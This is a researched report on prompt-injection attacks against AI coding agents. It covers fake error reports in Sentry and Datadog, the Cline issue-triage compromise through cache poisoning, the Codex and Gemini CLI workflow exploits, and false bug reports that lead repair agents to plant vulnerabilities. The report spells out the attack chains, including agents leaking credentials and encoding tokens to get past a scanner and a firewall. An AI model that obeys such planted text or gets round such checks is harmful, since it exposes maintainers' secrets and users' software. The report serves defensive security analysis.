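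The Datadog version resembles Agentjacking more closely. Datadog also gives websites a key, called a client token, for sending records from visitors' browsers, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these tokens. A web page needs the token to report errors, so every visitor receives it, although SC Media calls the tokens "leaked". In the demonstration, the attacker used one to plant a fake urgent diagnostic message. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the attacker's command, which stole cloud credentials.

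With Sentry, Tenet added a second agent to the chain, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer. Cursor queried Seer, which read the fake report and returned the attacker's fix as part of its analysis. Cursor then ran the malicious package. The recommendation arrived as a finding from Sentry, with no obvious sign that it had started as a stranger's text. An agent that checks only whether its information comes from a known service would accept it.

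Tenet also had one AI agent write an attack for another. The attacking agent used each refusal as a clue to what wording the target would accept, and revised the attack until the target ran the command. Pasquini and colleagues' fuzzer did not refine its attacks this way. Tenet ran both of its agents in a laboratory with memory switched off. An attacker who can buy the same coding agent as the victim could rehearse in the same way, and the victim would see only the final version.

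### How many companies are exposed, and what the vendors have said

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That claim probably comes from the article's figures that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable to the DNS attack only if it also lets an agent read the logs and change the settings. According to SC Media, Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, and only six of them were confirmed Fortune 500 companies. That is far fewer than the 250 implied by the article's claim, though Tenet may have missed many others.

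Tenet reported the attacks to all three vendors in June. It said before the talk that everything fixable had been fixed, and that the platforms acknowledge the underlying pattern "cannot be closed at their end." Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek quotes Cloudflare or Datadog directly, so this is Tenet's account of their position. The claim sounds right for Cloudflare's firewall logs, because analysts need to see what an attacker sent. But Cloudflare also provides the tool that changes DNS records, so it could require a person to confirm each change outside the conversation with the agent.

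Anthropic did fix a separate flaw that Tenet found in Claude Desktop, an ordinary bug that a patch could close. The bug meant that a malicious document could help data escape from the app's protected environment.

Tenet has an obvious interest in making the problem look serious. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported its commercial launch on 17 June, eight days after Tenet published Agentjacking. Tenet's sales sheet uses the same name for attacks through emails and customer records, and presents the company's product as the solution. Its June article claims that the only place left to catch the attack is "at the agent's runtime", where Tenet's product works. But in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Tenet advised denying agents outbound network access by default, which is an old network control that companies can set up without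 Tenet. The advice was based on the fact that this control alone stops both the malicious download and the data leak.

The attacks may still work. Sentry's documentation confirms that anyone can use a public key to submit errors, and Snyk had warned about agents reading those errors before Tenet published anything. The success rates are less certain because they come only from Tenet.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that criminals have used either attack. The cases in the press are Tenet's own tests and demonstrations. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because a company whose AWS keys were stolen this way might never connect the theft to an error report its agent read weeks earlier.

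### What changes when an alert starts the agent

Tenet's demonstrations all begin with a person asking an agent to look at errors or blocked requests. This offers little protection, because a prompt like "Fix unresolved Sentry issues" leaves the agent to find the reports and decide what to do about them, much as an automated prompt would. But the person who typed it may be watching when the agent tries to install an unfamiliar package.

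Cursor's automations can start an agent when a new Sentry issue appears, so a fake report can both start the agent and carry the attacker's instructions. Sentry's own automation requires a minimum number of events, which an attacker with the public key could reach by sending the same error ten times. The model that rates how fixable each issue is might also give a higher rating to a report with a clear explanation and a ready-made solution, though Tenet didn't test this in its demonstrations.

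Firewall alerts would be just as easy to set off, since the attacker can send as many bad requests as the alert requires. Companies can reduce the risk by letting errors from their own servers start an agent but not errors that anyone can submit.

Tenet recommends that a person approve every command an agent wants to run, which is tedious but possible for a developer at a keyboard. An unattended agent working at 3am would have to wait for someone to wake up, even though the company bought it to work without supervision. According to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*, Sentry describes its MCP server as designed for coding agents with a human in the loop, so a company that connects it to an unattended agent is not using it as designed.

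A malicious package could do less or more damage on a temporary cloud machine than on a developer's laptop. The machine may hold none of the developer's personal credentials, so the package could steal less. But if the company has given the machine a token for changing code or running systems, the attacker may get something more useful than the laptop's contents.

Tenet's success rates don't directly measure this case. Pasquini and colleagues tested agents started by an alert, but they counted the fixes the agents proposed, not the commands they ran. A better test would use a fake error to start a current coding agent with nobody watching, and record whether the agent runs the command in the error.

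## How can a public issue or comment lead to a compromised software release?

From 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could start an AI agent by opening an issue in the public repository of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Nobody had to approve the run, and the agent could execute shell commands. Eight days after Cline removed the agent, somebody used one of the company's publishing tokens to release an unauthorised version of its software.

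Security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* how an outsider could get those tokens through the title of a single issue, even though the agent had no permission to change Cline's code or publish anything.

### A triage job that anyone could start

The agent triaged new issues by reading each one, investigating it and writing a first response. Cline ran it with Anthropic's Claude Code Action. By default, that action works only for people who can change the repository, but Cline had turned this check off so that the agent could respond to anyone. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. The workflow inserted the title of every issue directly into the agent's prompt, among Cline's instructions.

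Khan wrote an issue title that looked like a tool's error message, with an instruction for the agent to install a helper package before continuing the triage. The package's address began with the name of Cline's own repository but led to a commit in an outsider's fork. npm lets a package run a script during installation, so the attacker's code would run before the model could read it.

Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt (Khan doesn't say how many there were). Pasquini and colleagues had no success with stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". Khan's issue title was also an order, but Khan tailored it to this job and requested something that developers do routinely.

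Cline had limited the job's GitHub token to reading code and writing to issues, so it could not push changes. The only other secret directly within reach was the API key for Anthropic's models. Judging by this access alone, an attacker could only have tampered with issues and run up Cline's AI bill.

### From the triage job to the release job

The triage job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases, which are daily test versions, because both jobs ran on the default branch, the project's main line of code. GitHub lets workflows save time by storing the packages they download in a cache for later runs. Any workflow can read and write the cache, even if its configuration never mentions caching.

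Nobody can overwrite an entry in this cache, and the triage job lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub limits each repository's cache to 10 GB unless the owner pays for more, and deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds its limit. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real entries, then save malicious files under the same names. The attacker could work out those names because Cline's nightly job built them from the operating system's name and a hash of a file in the public repository.

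This attack, called cache poisoning, had recently become easier. GitHub used to discard surplus cache entries only once every 24 hours. On 20 November 2025 it began discarding them immediately, so an attacker could flush and refill the cache within minutes, in a single run. Khan's research tool, Cacheract, automates the procedure, and anyone can download it.

With no further action from the attacker, the nightly job would then start at about 2am UTC, restore the poisoned files and run the malicious code. That job held the tokens for publishing to npm and to two stores for editor extensions, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and the independent OpenVSX.

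Cline's production release job didn't use the cache, but each of the three nightly tokens could still publish a version that ordinary users would install, many of them through automatic updates. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs. Both extension stores tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same identity. npm can restrict a token to a single package, but Cline used one package for both kinds of release.

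Cline later told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which had "helped reduce exposure". The approval step protects only releases that go through Cline's own workflow, because someone who holds the token can upload a package from any computer.

### Seven weeks, one wrong token and eight hours

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
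| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times, including a message to Cline's chief executive, and gets nothing beyond a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests a poisoned cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its tokens |
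| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials; Khan warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26am Pacific time | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30am | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

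The assurance on 11 February was wrong. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. Cline now tests whether the old credential still works.

The unauthorised version differed from the previous one in its version number and one added line, which installed another program, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, and the Cline tool itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. The official vulnerability record, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low.

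That rating fairly describes what the package did but reflects little of what the token made possible. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same line could have installed a program that steals passwords. The tool had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. At an even pace, that would be about 4,300 in eight hours, though not every download is a person installing the latest version. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared, according to the company's report in the same database, so most of the eight hours passed after somebody outside Cline had noticed the problem.

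### What nobody has confirmed about the theft

Cline accepts that the triage workflow was open to prompt injection and that an attacker could have reached the publishing tokens through the cache. Somebody did publish with a stolen npm token on 17 February, but it is an inference that they got the token this way. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done in the triage job but doesn't state how this attacker got the token. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

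The circumstantial evidence is strong. In the failed nightly jobs, the final clean-up step failed without any output. This is rare, and Khan recognised it as a trace that Cacheract leaves when its changes don't work properly. The anonymous emailer claimed to have a working npm credential a week before somebody used one. The thief probably had the token before Khan's post appeared, because Cline removed the agent within half an hour of the post and took the cache out of its publishing jobs the same day.

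But these clues are stronger evidence of a poisoned cache than of a malicious issue. Khan calls the triage workflow the "most obvious path" into the cache but acknowledges that the intruder's starting point is unclear. Neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that carried the payload, and Khan denies openly testing the attack on Cline's real repository. The thief and the person who published the package could also be different people.

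Later writers have tended to drop this uncertainty. For example, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites Cline as a case in which prompt injection through an issue led to the unauthorised package. That is probably what happened, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* observes that the long-lived token let the attacker bypass the trusted publishing process that Cline had set up. Cline now publishes to npm only through that process, which verifies the workflow run behind each release and leaves no lasting token to steal. Malicious code already running inside the release job could still publish while the job lasts. Cline also removed the cache from its release jobs, which keeps such code from getting in through the cache.

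### The same route at OpenAI

Nine months after Khan's disclosure, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) reported a similar exploit chain against a much larger target. The two researchers, from the security company Depi, started with a workflow in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, read new issues in its own public repository and suggested labels for them. From there, they gained control of the pipeline that publishes Codex on npm, where developers download it millions of times a month.

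OpenAI's set-up was harder to attack than Cline's. The injected text gave the researchers control only inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep an agent's commands away from the rest of the machine. They escaped through debugging channels in the machine's temporary folder and read secrets from the memory of another process. They then poisoned the cache, as in the Cline case. They didn't release a malicious version, and they published the details with OpenAI's permission.

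The first step in this chain was already public. In May, Wang and colleagues had used a simplified version of the same labelling workflow as their main example of the problem. They pointed out that it put each issue's title and body into the prompt and let any user start the agent. Because the workflow was only supposed to produce labels, an observer might have concluded that an attacker could do little more than get some issues mislabelled.

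### Keys that leak through the project's own pages

Stealing a release token through the cache takes several steps, but in many projects the agent already has valuable keys, and an attacker only has to get it to reveal them. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, written for the security company Aikido, described this attack in December 2025, shortly before Cline added its agent. Khan later noted that Aikido's work had described the exact mistake Cline made.

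Aikido's main example was the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, where a Gemini model triaged new issues. The workflow put each issue's title and body into the prompt. The agent could run only four shell commands, mostly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but it had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Daelman's test issue described a problem with a login button and included a fake extra instruction for the agent. The agent followed it and wrote two of these credentials into the issue's text, where anyone could have read them. Aikido ran the test in a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman also claims that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same weakness, but does not name them.

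Google's workflow passed the issue text through environment variables, a standard precaution that keeps the shell from running the text as a command. The precaution made no difference here because the model still read the text.

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan showed that the same attack pattern worked against agents from three vendors. Guan called it Comment and Control because the attacker sends instructions and collects the stolen keys entirely through GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits two Johns Hopkins University researchers with helping, and ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reprints Guan's account.

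Guan attacked Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems, by putting the payload in a pull request's title. The agent had no limits on its tools and inherited every secret in its environment. It ran the injected commands and posted the keys on the pull request as a "security finding". Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked the command Guan had used to list the secrets, and paid $100. It also said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan replied that a different command would reveal the same secrets. However, GitHub doesn't give secrets to pull requests from forks by default, so this attack works only if the project has changed that setting.

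Google's Gemini action followed instructions in an issue's title and comments and posted its own API key in public. Google paid $1,337 for the finding.

GitHub's Copilot agent was the best protected of the three. Guan hid instructions in an issue using an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent still receives. Somebody on the project then had to assign the harmless-looking issue to Copilot. GitHub had removed secrets from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, but other processes on the machine still had them, and the agent could read them there. A scanner checked outgoing changes for anything that looked like a token, so the agent encoded the tokens. A firewall blocked most of the internet but allowed GitHub, so the agent sent them out in an ordinary pull request. GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue, but later reopened it, paid $500 and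 said it was exploring tighter restrictions.

### The vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged had disclosed the individual flaws in late July and showed the complete attack chains at the conference. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) gives the outcome for each vendor.

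An issue led Anthropic's agent to run the attacker's code, read arbitrary files and reveal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches and assigned the flaw CVE-2026-54316. Meged also bypassed the limits on which shell commands Google's Gemini CLI could run, stole credentials and could have tampered with the software. Google rated this flaw 10 out of 10. It then changed how much Gemini CLI trusts its environment when it runs unattended, even though this broke some customers' setups.

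The Codex attack relied on AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents read when they start work. OpenAI's workflow ran the agent in several stages that shared the same files. An attacker who got the agent to edit AGENTS.md in one stage could plant instructions that the agent would treat as the project's own in the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now documents the file as untrusted input. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) adds that customers have to change their own workflows, because a product update doesn't solve the problem.

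Novee stresses that all three repositories used the vendors' default configurations. If so, a customer who followed the vendor's example could have the same flaw without making Cline's mistake of switching off a safety check. Microsoft had reported in June that issue text could make Claude Code's GitHub action expose a workflow's secrets. GMO Flatt Security also found a way around the action's check on who may start it.

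Some of these weaknesses exist outside GitHub too. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven attacks in temporary repositories, using real GitHub workflows with agents from four AI providers. Two of the attacks, which used a project's configuration files, also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

On 21 July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for storing and building code. The attacker hides a comment in the description of a pull request. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) explains that the AI agent that reads the comment acts with a developer's permissions. These may cover far more than the project under review, and Manifold's demonstration used them to leak data from other projects. Microsoft had built a safeguard against hidden instructions but left one route unprotected, according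 to *Invisible Ink* (2026).

Many Azure DevOps projects are private, so the attacker may first need an account with access to one. A contractor on a minor project might have such an account. The attack also resulted in a leak rather than a malicious release, much like Levi's *GitLost*, in which an issue in a public repository got GitHub's own agent to reveal private ones.

### How many public projects are exposed

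In the broadest survey of vulnerable workflows, Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows that used AI-assisted actions, from 10,792 public repositories, and built a tool to trace text written by outsiders through each one. The tool looks for two patterns. In the first, the text reaches an agent that can itself take actions such as editing files. In the second, the agent only writes an answer, but a later step in the workflow acts on it. OpenAI's labelling workflow had both patterns. Codex read the issue, and a separate script then applied whatever labels Codex returned.

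The tool reported 519 possible vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable, including 343 that were previously unreported. Since one workflow can contain several vulnerabilities, at most 3.7% of the workflows had a confirmed exploitable vulnerability.

A workflow can be "exploitable" without giving an attacker a way to publish a malicious release. Wang and colleagues include cases in which an outsider can steer the agent into choosing labels or posting comments, which may be no more than a nuisance. However, they leave out cache poisoning and sandbox escapes, which turned seemingly minor jobs at Cline and OpenAI into routes to the release pipeline. Their count therefore can't show how many projects a single issue could put in Cline's situation. Counting those would require checking what each agent's job shares with the jobs that publish software.

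They also examined 1,033 actions, the ready-made components from which people build workflows. Only 21 had an explicit setting for who may start the AI. Of the 1,033 actions, 160 were full agents, 572 used a language model without giving it tools, and 301 did not use a language model. Even if all 21 actions with the setting were full agents, only about 13% of the full agents would have it.

The researchers reported 187 of the new vulnerabilities to the affected projects but received only 26 replies. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the vulnerabilities by the time of publication. This lack of response is evidently common, as Khan's messages to Cline also went unanswered for five weeks.

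### Attacks that people have actually attempted

Strangers already send malicious issues to projects in bulk. On 1 September 2026, somebody posted to 61 public repositories, mostly within 43 minutes. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises the findings of the security company Radware, which counted at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments, each containing a hidden shell command. Radware found evidence that the command ran in two cases but couldn't tell whether it had changed any code.

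This campaign exploited an older mistake and didn't depend on AI agents. The targeted workflows copied an outsider's text directly into a shell script, and Google's use of environment variables would have stopped the attack. The campaign shows that attackers know about automation that a public post can trigger, and that trying dozens of projects at once takes them very little effort.

The best evidence on attacks against the agents themselves comes from a census by two Radware researchers, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026). They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents. After filtering with AI models and checking the results by hand, they found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items.

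More than half of these attackers targeted a project's own triage, review or build agent, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so they had probably read the project's workflow files first. One attack, in July 2026, targeted the Gemini CLI repository, which Aikido had used as its main example seven months earlier. The visible issue was a believable bug report about special characters in API keys. Hidden instructions cited a made-up "maintenance verification mode" and told the agent that looks for duplicate issues to copy the project's GitHub token into a variable named after that agent's usual output. Any later step that printed or posted the variable would have leaked the token. The payload also encoded the token, which defeats GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in its logs.

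The census doesn't establish how many of these 43 attempts succeeded against their real targets. Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Projects have an incentive to use small, cheap models for triage because they have to process every incoming issue.

The census also covers only hidden text. Khan's payload for Cline was visible in an issue title, and the titles Guan used against Anthropic and Google were also visible, so this kind of search would miss all of them. Searching visible text for suspicious phrases works badly on GitHub because so many people there discuss prompt injection. When Nakibly and Babo tried it on one month of posts, 116 of the 123 candidates they reviewed were false alarms, such as bug reports that quoted an attack. The true number of attempts is therefore higher than 43, possibly much higher.

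The census found 2,281 pieces of hidden text for AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments. Only about 2% were attacks, while about two thirds were markers that projects used to coordinate their own agents, for example to record which agent was working on an issue or to hand over a task. This use grew fivefold in four months. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 such markers recording that somebody had approved a change or that a check could be skipped. The markers are plain text in a public thread, so a stranger can copy the format and post a false approval. An agent that accepts markers without checking who posted them would treat the false approval as real.

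## Can a false bug report produce insecure code that passes review?

An attacker could use a false bug report to get a coding agent to write a vulnerability. The agent would read the report, make the requested change and submit a patch containing the vulnerability. It wouldn't need to run strange commands or leak keys, and it might have only the permissions its task requires.

An attacker can report a security check as a bug. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025) gives an example from Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. Django has a function that strips HTML tags from text. To fix a vulnerability, Django's developers made the function reject text with a very long unclosed tag that contains at least 50 opening brackets.

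The researchers had a language model write a bug report in the voice of an irritated developer. According to the report, the new check was breaking legitimate pages with long tags, but a long tag alone doesn't trigger the check. The report named the vulnerability, with the word "fixed" in quotation marks, and listed the lines to remove. It also included a suggested setting to turn the check off, in case anyone objected.

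The agent removed the check anyway. GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, raised no alerts. An automated review by GitHub's Copilot summarised the patch as removing a "now-unused" search pattern, but the pattern was unused only because the same patch had deleted the code that used it.

### Fifty-one false reports

Przymus and colleagues tested SWE-agent, an automated program repair (bug-fixing) agent running Claude Sonnet 4, on copies of Django and four other well-known Python projects. They wrote 51 false bug reports with a small open model that runs on a home computer. SWE-agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

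Thirteen of the reports were meant only to waste effort, for example by requesting a file with the digits of pi written out in English. Of the other 38 attacks, 33 (87%) succeeded.

| Aim of the report | Reports | Attacker's goal achieved | Patch failed the project's tests | Best filter flagged the report | Copilot's review hinted at a security problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
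| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Put malicious code in the tests | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Waste effort | 13 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Tests caught half of the attempts to undo a security fix, probably because developers often add a test along with such a fix. The tests caught none of the attacks that put malicious code in the tests. That code runs as soon as the project tests the patch, usually before anyone decides whether to merge it.

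The best filter was a general model, OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted to check whether anything about the report was suspicious. It flagged 24 of the 51 false reports and 3 of 100 real ones. Among Meta's specialised detectors, the PromptGuard models, which look for injected instructions, flagged three reports, and the LlamaGuard models, which look for harmful requests, flagged none. They probably missed most of the false reports because a request to remove a troublesome check looks like any other bug report.

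CodeQL found nothing wrong with any of the patches. Copilot's review gave security hints on 30 of them, but it displayed only one prominently, as a high-confidence comment. It put many of the others under "low confidence", where a reader has to click to see them. Somebody also has to recognise that a hint points to an attack. Even if a person acted correctly on every hint, o4-mini and Copilot together would have stopped only 35 of the 51 attacks.

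A developer and a security specialist also read all the reports. Both found the reports plausible at first glance but thought that a person who looked more closely would stop most of them. They easily spotted requests to send a server's settings to an outside address, but found requests to undo a security fix harder to spot. They presumably knew that they were reading attacks, whereas a maintainer with many open issues would not know this.

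### Patches that fix the bug and add a flaw

A maintainer might question a patch that removes a security check. An attacker can avoid this scrutiny by starting from a real bug and getting the agent to add a vulnerability while fixing it. The patch then fixes the bug described in its title, and the tests confirm the fix.

*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWExploit, a tool that alters bug reports so that a repair agent writes insecure code that passes review. It takes a genuine bug report and, among the functions involved in the bug, finds one that receives text as input. A language model then adds a false error trace, a false requirement and altered code for reproducing the bug. Together these suggest that the function needs an extra branch, which is code that runs only under a certain condition. The branch contains the vulnerability, and the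 condition is a special string that only the attacker would send. The project's tests never send that string, so they never run the vulnerable code. SWExploit tries the report on a repair agent and revises it up to ten times, until the agent both writes the branch and connects it to the rest of the program.

Chen and colleagues used real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of 300 repair tasks. They tested three agents with versions of Claude from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Depending on the agent and model, 71% to 91% of the correct patches contained the vulnerability. In the main experiment, the vulnerability let an attacker run commands on the machine.

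These percentages count only patches that fixed the bug, which the older models often failed to do. SWE-agent with Sonnet 4 fixed the bug in 45% of attempts, and 87% of those fixes were vulnerable, so an attacker would have got a working but vulnerable patch from about 39% of reports. The researchers also tried to exploit the flaws with handwritten inputs and succeeded on 45% of this agent's correct patches, or about 20% of all its attempts to fix the bug. The share of exploitable patches may be higher, because the researchers tried only a limited set of inputs.

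Some of the same researchers later tested newer models. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 750 false reports from 150 real bugs, pairing each bug with five kinds of vulnerability. One report, about a miscalculation in the Python astronomy library astropy, added a requirement that the function first consult an "external resolver". The agent corrected the calculation and also added code that reads a setting from the computer's environment and runs whatever command it finds there.

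With a simple agent called mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 Mini produced patches that passed the tests and contained the planted flaw in 52.5% of cases, compared with 54.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% for DeepSeek-R. GPT-5 Mini fixed more of the real bugs when it worked from the false reports (63.5%) than from the originals (55.3%), perhaps because the attacker's version included more detailed instructions.

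These rates probably overstate the danger for two reasons. The benchmark includes only false reports that had already worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The flaws also depend on environment variables, which are settings on the machine that runs the program. An outsider usually can't change these on someone else's server, and one who can may already have broken in. SWExploit's special strings are more useful to an outsider, who may be able to send one through an ordinary web form.

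Trad and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5, now about a year old, but only on the 206 reports that had already fooled all three of the other models. It produced working patches with the planted flaw in 85.4% of those cases. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions so well. But Opus's rate isn't comparable with the other models' rates, because they were tested on the full benchmark. Its rate on all 750 reports could be anywhere from about 23%, if it resisted all of the other 544, to 96%, if it was fooled by all of them. The test therefore doesn't show whether Opus is more or less vulnerable than the weaker models.

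Existing defences caught only some of these patches. Semgrep, which scans code for known dangerous patterns, flagged between 32% and 40% of the successful malicious patches, and Bandit, a similar tool, flagged between 10% and 13%. AI judges did best when they could compare the report, the patch and the scanner's findings. With all three, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right about 76% of the time.

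According to the judges' explanations for 600 of their misses, the judge mistook the malicious code for part of an ordinary fix or feature in 359 cases. In another 161, it looked for an explicit statement of bad intent, which a sensible attacker would not include. One report requested a harmless-sounding option to skip certain checks. The resulting patch also searched the machine's settings for secrets and wrote fingerprints of them to disk, and the judge accepted this as part of the feature.

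### Agents also write insecure code by themselves

Coding agents often write vulnerable code even when nobody is attacking them. In SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, the agent that wrote the most working code solved 57% of tasks, but only 11.8% securely, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Telling agents which kinds of weakness to avoid improved security by only about three percentage points and made them fail more tasks.

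Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate with GPT-4o mini in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 insecure patches that had passed the functional checks, or about 17%. Some of the systems they tested included a second AI agent as a reviewer, but these reviewers hadn't stopped the flaw in the confirmed cases.

Such mistakes make an attack harder to recognize. A maintainer who finds a vulnerability in an agent's patch will reasonably assume that the agent made a mistake, and may fix the code without rechecking the bug report.

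### How Copilot wrote a workflow that strangers could run

Adnan Khan, who later exposed the flaw at Cline, found a way to make GitHub's Copilot agent add an exploitable workflow to a project. He describes the attack in *Copilot or Coconspirator* and reported it to GitHub two days after the agent's preview release on 19 May 2025. When a maintainer assigns the agent an issue, it writes the code, pushes it to a new branch in the project's own repository and opens a pull request. A maintainer could not have prevented the attack by reading the issue carefully, because the malicious text wasn't there yet.

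The attacker opens a reasonable feature request. In the test, Khan requested a document about human-friendly software development. The maintainer reads the issue, sees nothing wrong and assigns it to Copilot. The attacker immediately edits the issue to add instructions before Copilot reads it. Khan put the instructions in a link's URL, where a casual reader wouldn't see them even in the edited version. The attacker then restores the original wording and deletes the edit from the issue's history, all within seconds.

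The instructions told Copilot to add a workflow that would check the style of incoming pull requests. The workflow would use a checking tool that the attacker controlled and pass it one of the project's secrets. It would also use GitHub's pull_request_target trigger, which runs a workflow with the project's own privileges even when the pull request comes from a stranger.

GitHub had anticipated that Copilot might write a dangerous workflow, so it required someone with write access to approve every workflow run that Copilot triggered, but not runs that other people triggered. The attacker only had to open a pull request against Copilot's new branch. The workflow then ran immediately, without anyone having to approve or merge Copilot's work, and gave the attacker the repository's secrets and a token that could change its code.

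GitHub fixed the problem in stages. By 23 May 2025, pull requests against a branch that Copilot had created no longer started such workflows. In July, GitHub stopped attackers from slipping in an edit after the assignment and paid Khan a bounty. Since 8 December 2025, the pull_request_target trigger has used only the version of a workflow on the project's default branch, so a workflow on an unmerged branch can't run this way. Khan had also reported a related flaw, which still worked on 2 December 2025. He has not published its details.

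GitHub doesn't count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, and Khan largely agrees, because whoever assigns an issue is responsible for checking it. But he distinguishes text that most people wouldn't check from text that nobody could have checked. Only the second kind gets past a careful maintainer, which is why the edit after the assignment made the flaw more serious.

### What reviewers see and what they merge

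A human reviewer usually starts with the agent's own explanation of its fix, which may be more convincing than the text the attacker planted. In the SocialNet attack by Pasquini and colleagues, for example, the agent added the web server's exact version to the planted diagnosis. A reviewer who confirmed the version might trust the rest of the diagnosis more, although the version number is no evidence that the server caused the errors.

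Pasquini and colleagues warn that such details could help a false diagnosis get past both human and AI reviewers. They didn't test this on reviewers, but it seems likely. An attacker who doesn't know the system's internals might be given away by a vague or slightly wrong description, but the agent fills the gaps with facts about the system.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on real reviews. It covers 675 security-related pull requests that five coding agents submitted to public GitHub projects, nearly all in 2025. Projects had merged 52.4% of them. Semgrep scans of the code before and after each change found that 104 of the pull requests (15.4%) added at least one new weakness.

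If reviewers were catching these weaknesses, they should be much rarer in the merged pull requests than in the rejected ones. Counts worked out from the study's percentages show hardly any difference:

| Agent | Merged, with a new weakness | Rejected, with a new weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5 of 22 | 1 of 9 |
| Copilot | 13 of 110 | 15 of 103 |
| Cursor | 3 of 27 | 3 of 15 |
| Devin | 15 of 74 | 10 of 76 |
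| OpenAI Codex | 15 of 121 | 0 of 16 |
| All | 51 of 354 (14.4%) | 29 of 219 (13.2%) |

Scanners like Semgrep raise many false alarms, so reviewers may have looked at some of these warnings and rightly dismissed them. Reviewers did reject the pull request with the most warnings, 109. But Rabbi and colleagues found that projects often rejected pull requests for reasons unrelated to security, such as inactivity or missing tests. The merge decision is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone checked the code for vulnerabilities.

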